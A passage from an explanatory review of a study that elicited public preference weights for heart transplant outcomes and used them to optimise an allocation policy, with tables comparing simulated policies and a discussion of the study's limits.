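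The researchers looked for signs of more complex preferences by giving language models the earlier answers of the 13 participants who had explained some of their choices. The weighted sum predicted 82.3 percent of these participants' further answers. The language models predicted 65 to 73 percent alone and 72 to 79 percent with the learned weights as a guide. The best of these results was only four answers behind the weighted sum, out of 130. A third approach, which used the weighted sum for clear cases and a language model for close ones, got 6 to 10 fewer answers right than the weighted sum alone, so the explanations didn't help even in close cases.

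This modestly supports a weighted sum. At least two of the three language models were small, and a stronger one might have used the explanations better. The researchers also didn't test a simple nonlinear formula, such as one in which each additional life year counts for less.

### What the weights mean

The table shows the average weights. The last column, calculated from these weights, shows how large a change in each outcome is worth one extra life year per heart.

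| Outcome | Scale | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Worth one life year per heart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Life years gained per heart | 5–22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 | 1 year |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 50–100% | 0.28 | 0.20 | 4 points |
| Transplant within a year | 40–100% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 11 points |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 20–80% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 15 points |
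| Transplant rate, hard to match | 20–80% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 13 points |
| Distance travelled | 0–1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 | 540 miles |

Zilberstein and colleagues describe life years as the most prioritised outcome, but this depends on the scales used for the outcomes. If the survival scale ran from 0 to 100 percent instead of from 50 to 100, the same preferences would give survival a weight of 0.44 and life years a weight of 0.29. The trade-offs in the last column would not change.

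The weights also can't be compared directly with those from the OPTN exercise, in which good prospects after a transplant counted for only 6 percent. Life years gained depend on how long a patient would survive without a transplant, so they partly reflect urgency, which the public weighted most heavily. The participants and the questions were different too.

Averaging hides large disagreements. For hard-to-match patients, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so a few people must have cared about this outcome far more than most. The average also treats everyone's preferences as equally strong overall.

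### From weights to a policy

A transplant policy has to allocate each heart before anyone knows which hearts and patients will arrive next. The researchers used US records from January to March 2019 to calculate which allocation would have been best in hindsight, according to the average weights. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions, using a method adapted from their earlier paper, *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026). When a heart arrives, the policy adds a correction from the network to each patient's predicted gain in life years and gives the heart to the patient with the highest total.

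They used the records from April to December 2019 to compare it with the existing policy and a rule that gives each heart to the patient with the highest predicted gain in life years. The last column shows the best allocation in hindsight, which no real policy could achieve.

| Outcome | Existing policy | Life-years rule | Optimised policy | Best in hindsight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
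| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of best utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

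The optimised policy does better than the existing one on everything except distance. But the shares in the last row depend on the utility scale's arbitrary zero. For example, the scale for survival starts at 50 percent. If it started at 0 percent and each percentage point kept the same value, the shares would be 0.79, 0.95 and 0.97, although nobody's preferences would have changed. Wherever the zero is set, the life-years rule closes 77 percent of the gap between the existing policy and the best allocation, and the optimised policy closes 84 percent.

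### How much the precise weights added

Most of the improvement therefore required no survey. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues, 2025) had already found that a rule of this kind did better than the existing policy in simulation. The optimised policy's further gain comes almost entirely from higher transplant rates for the two disadvantaged groups, which reduce life years by 0.11 per heart. At the average weights, the net gain is equivalent to about half a life year per heart, or some 1,750 life years across the roughly 3,500 hearts transplanted each year, so a difference of three percentage points can still matter a great deal.

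The three policies would rank in the same order if all six outcomes had equal weights, so the ranking didn't depend on precise weights. The second-largest weight, on survival without a transplant, made almost no difference because this survival rate was between 87.3 and 87.6 percent under all three policies. The participants had answered questions in which it could be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) makes the general point that an adviser doesn't need to know the utilities of outcomes that can't occur in the current situation.

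The program needed some weights to have anything to optimise. But the researchers didn't test a policy optimised for equal weights, or for weights from a ten-question survey. If such a policy performed almost as well, the other thirty questions would have added little for this set of patients and donors. Precise weights could still become useful if changes in medicine or donor supply created new trade-offs.

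### Would people prefer the result?

The optimised policy was trained to maximise utility under the same average weights used to calculate all the utilities in the table. These utilities show that the training worked, but not that the weights describe what people want. The researchers could easily test that directly by showing participants the outcomes of the three policies, without saying which was which, and asking which they preferred. Finding each person's favourite would take only two comparisons.

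The life years in the table are also predictions, since nobody knows how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else. The life-years rule picks the patient with the highest prediction, so it tends to pick patients whose predictions are too high. The optimised policy relies on the same predictions. Part of both policies' large lead over the existing one may therefore come from overestimated life years.

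The simulation also assumes that hospitals would have treated and listed the 2019 patients in the same way under any policy. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, argue that designers can't ignore how hospitals react to a policy. Under the current rules, a patient's priority depends heavily on which heart-support device they have, and commenters told OPTN that these rules may have given temporary devices too much priority. More than 60 percent of adults in the most urgent category are there because their hospital requested an exception. A new scoring formula would give hospitals different incentives, and the 2019 records can't show how they would treat and list patients in response.
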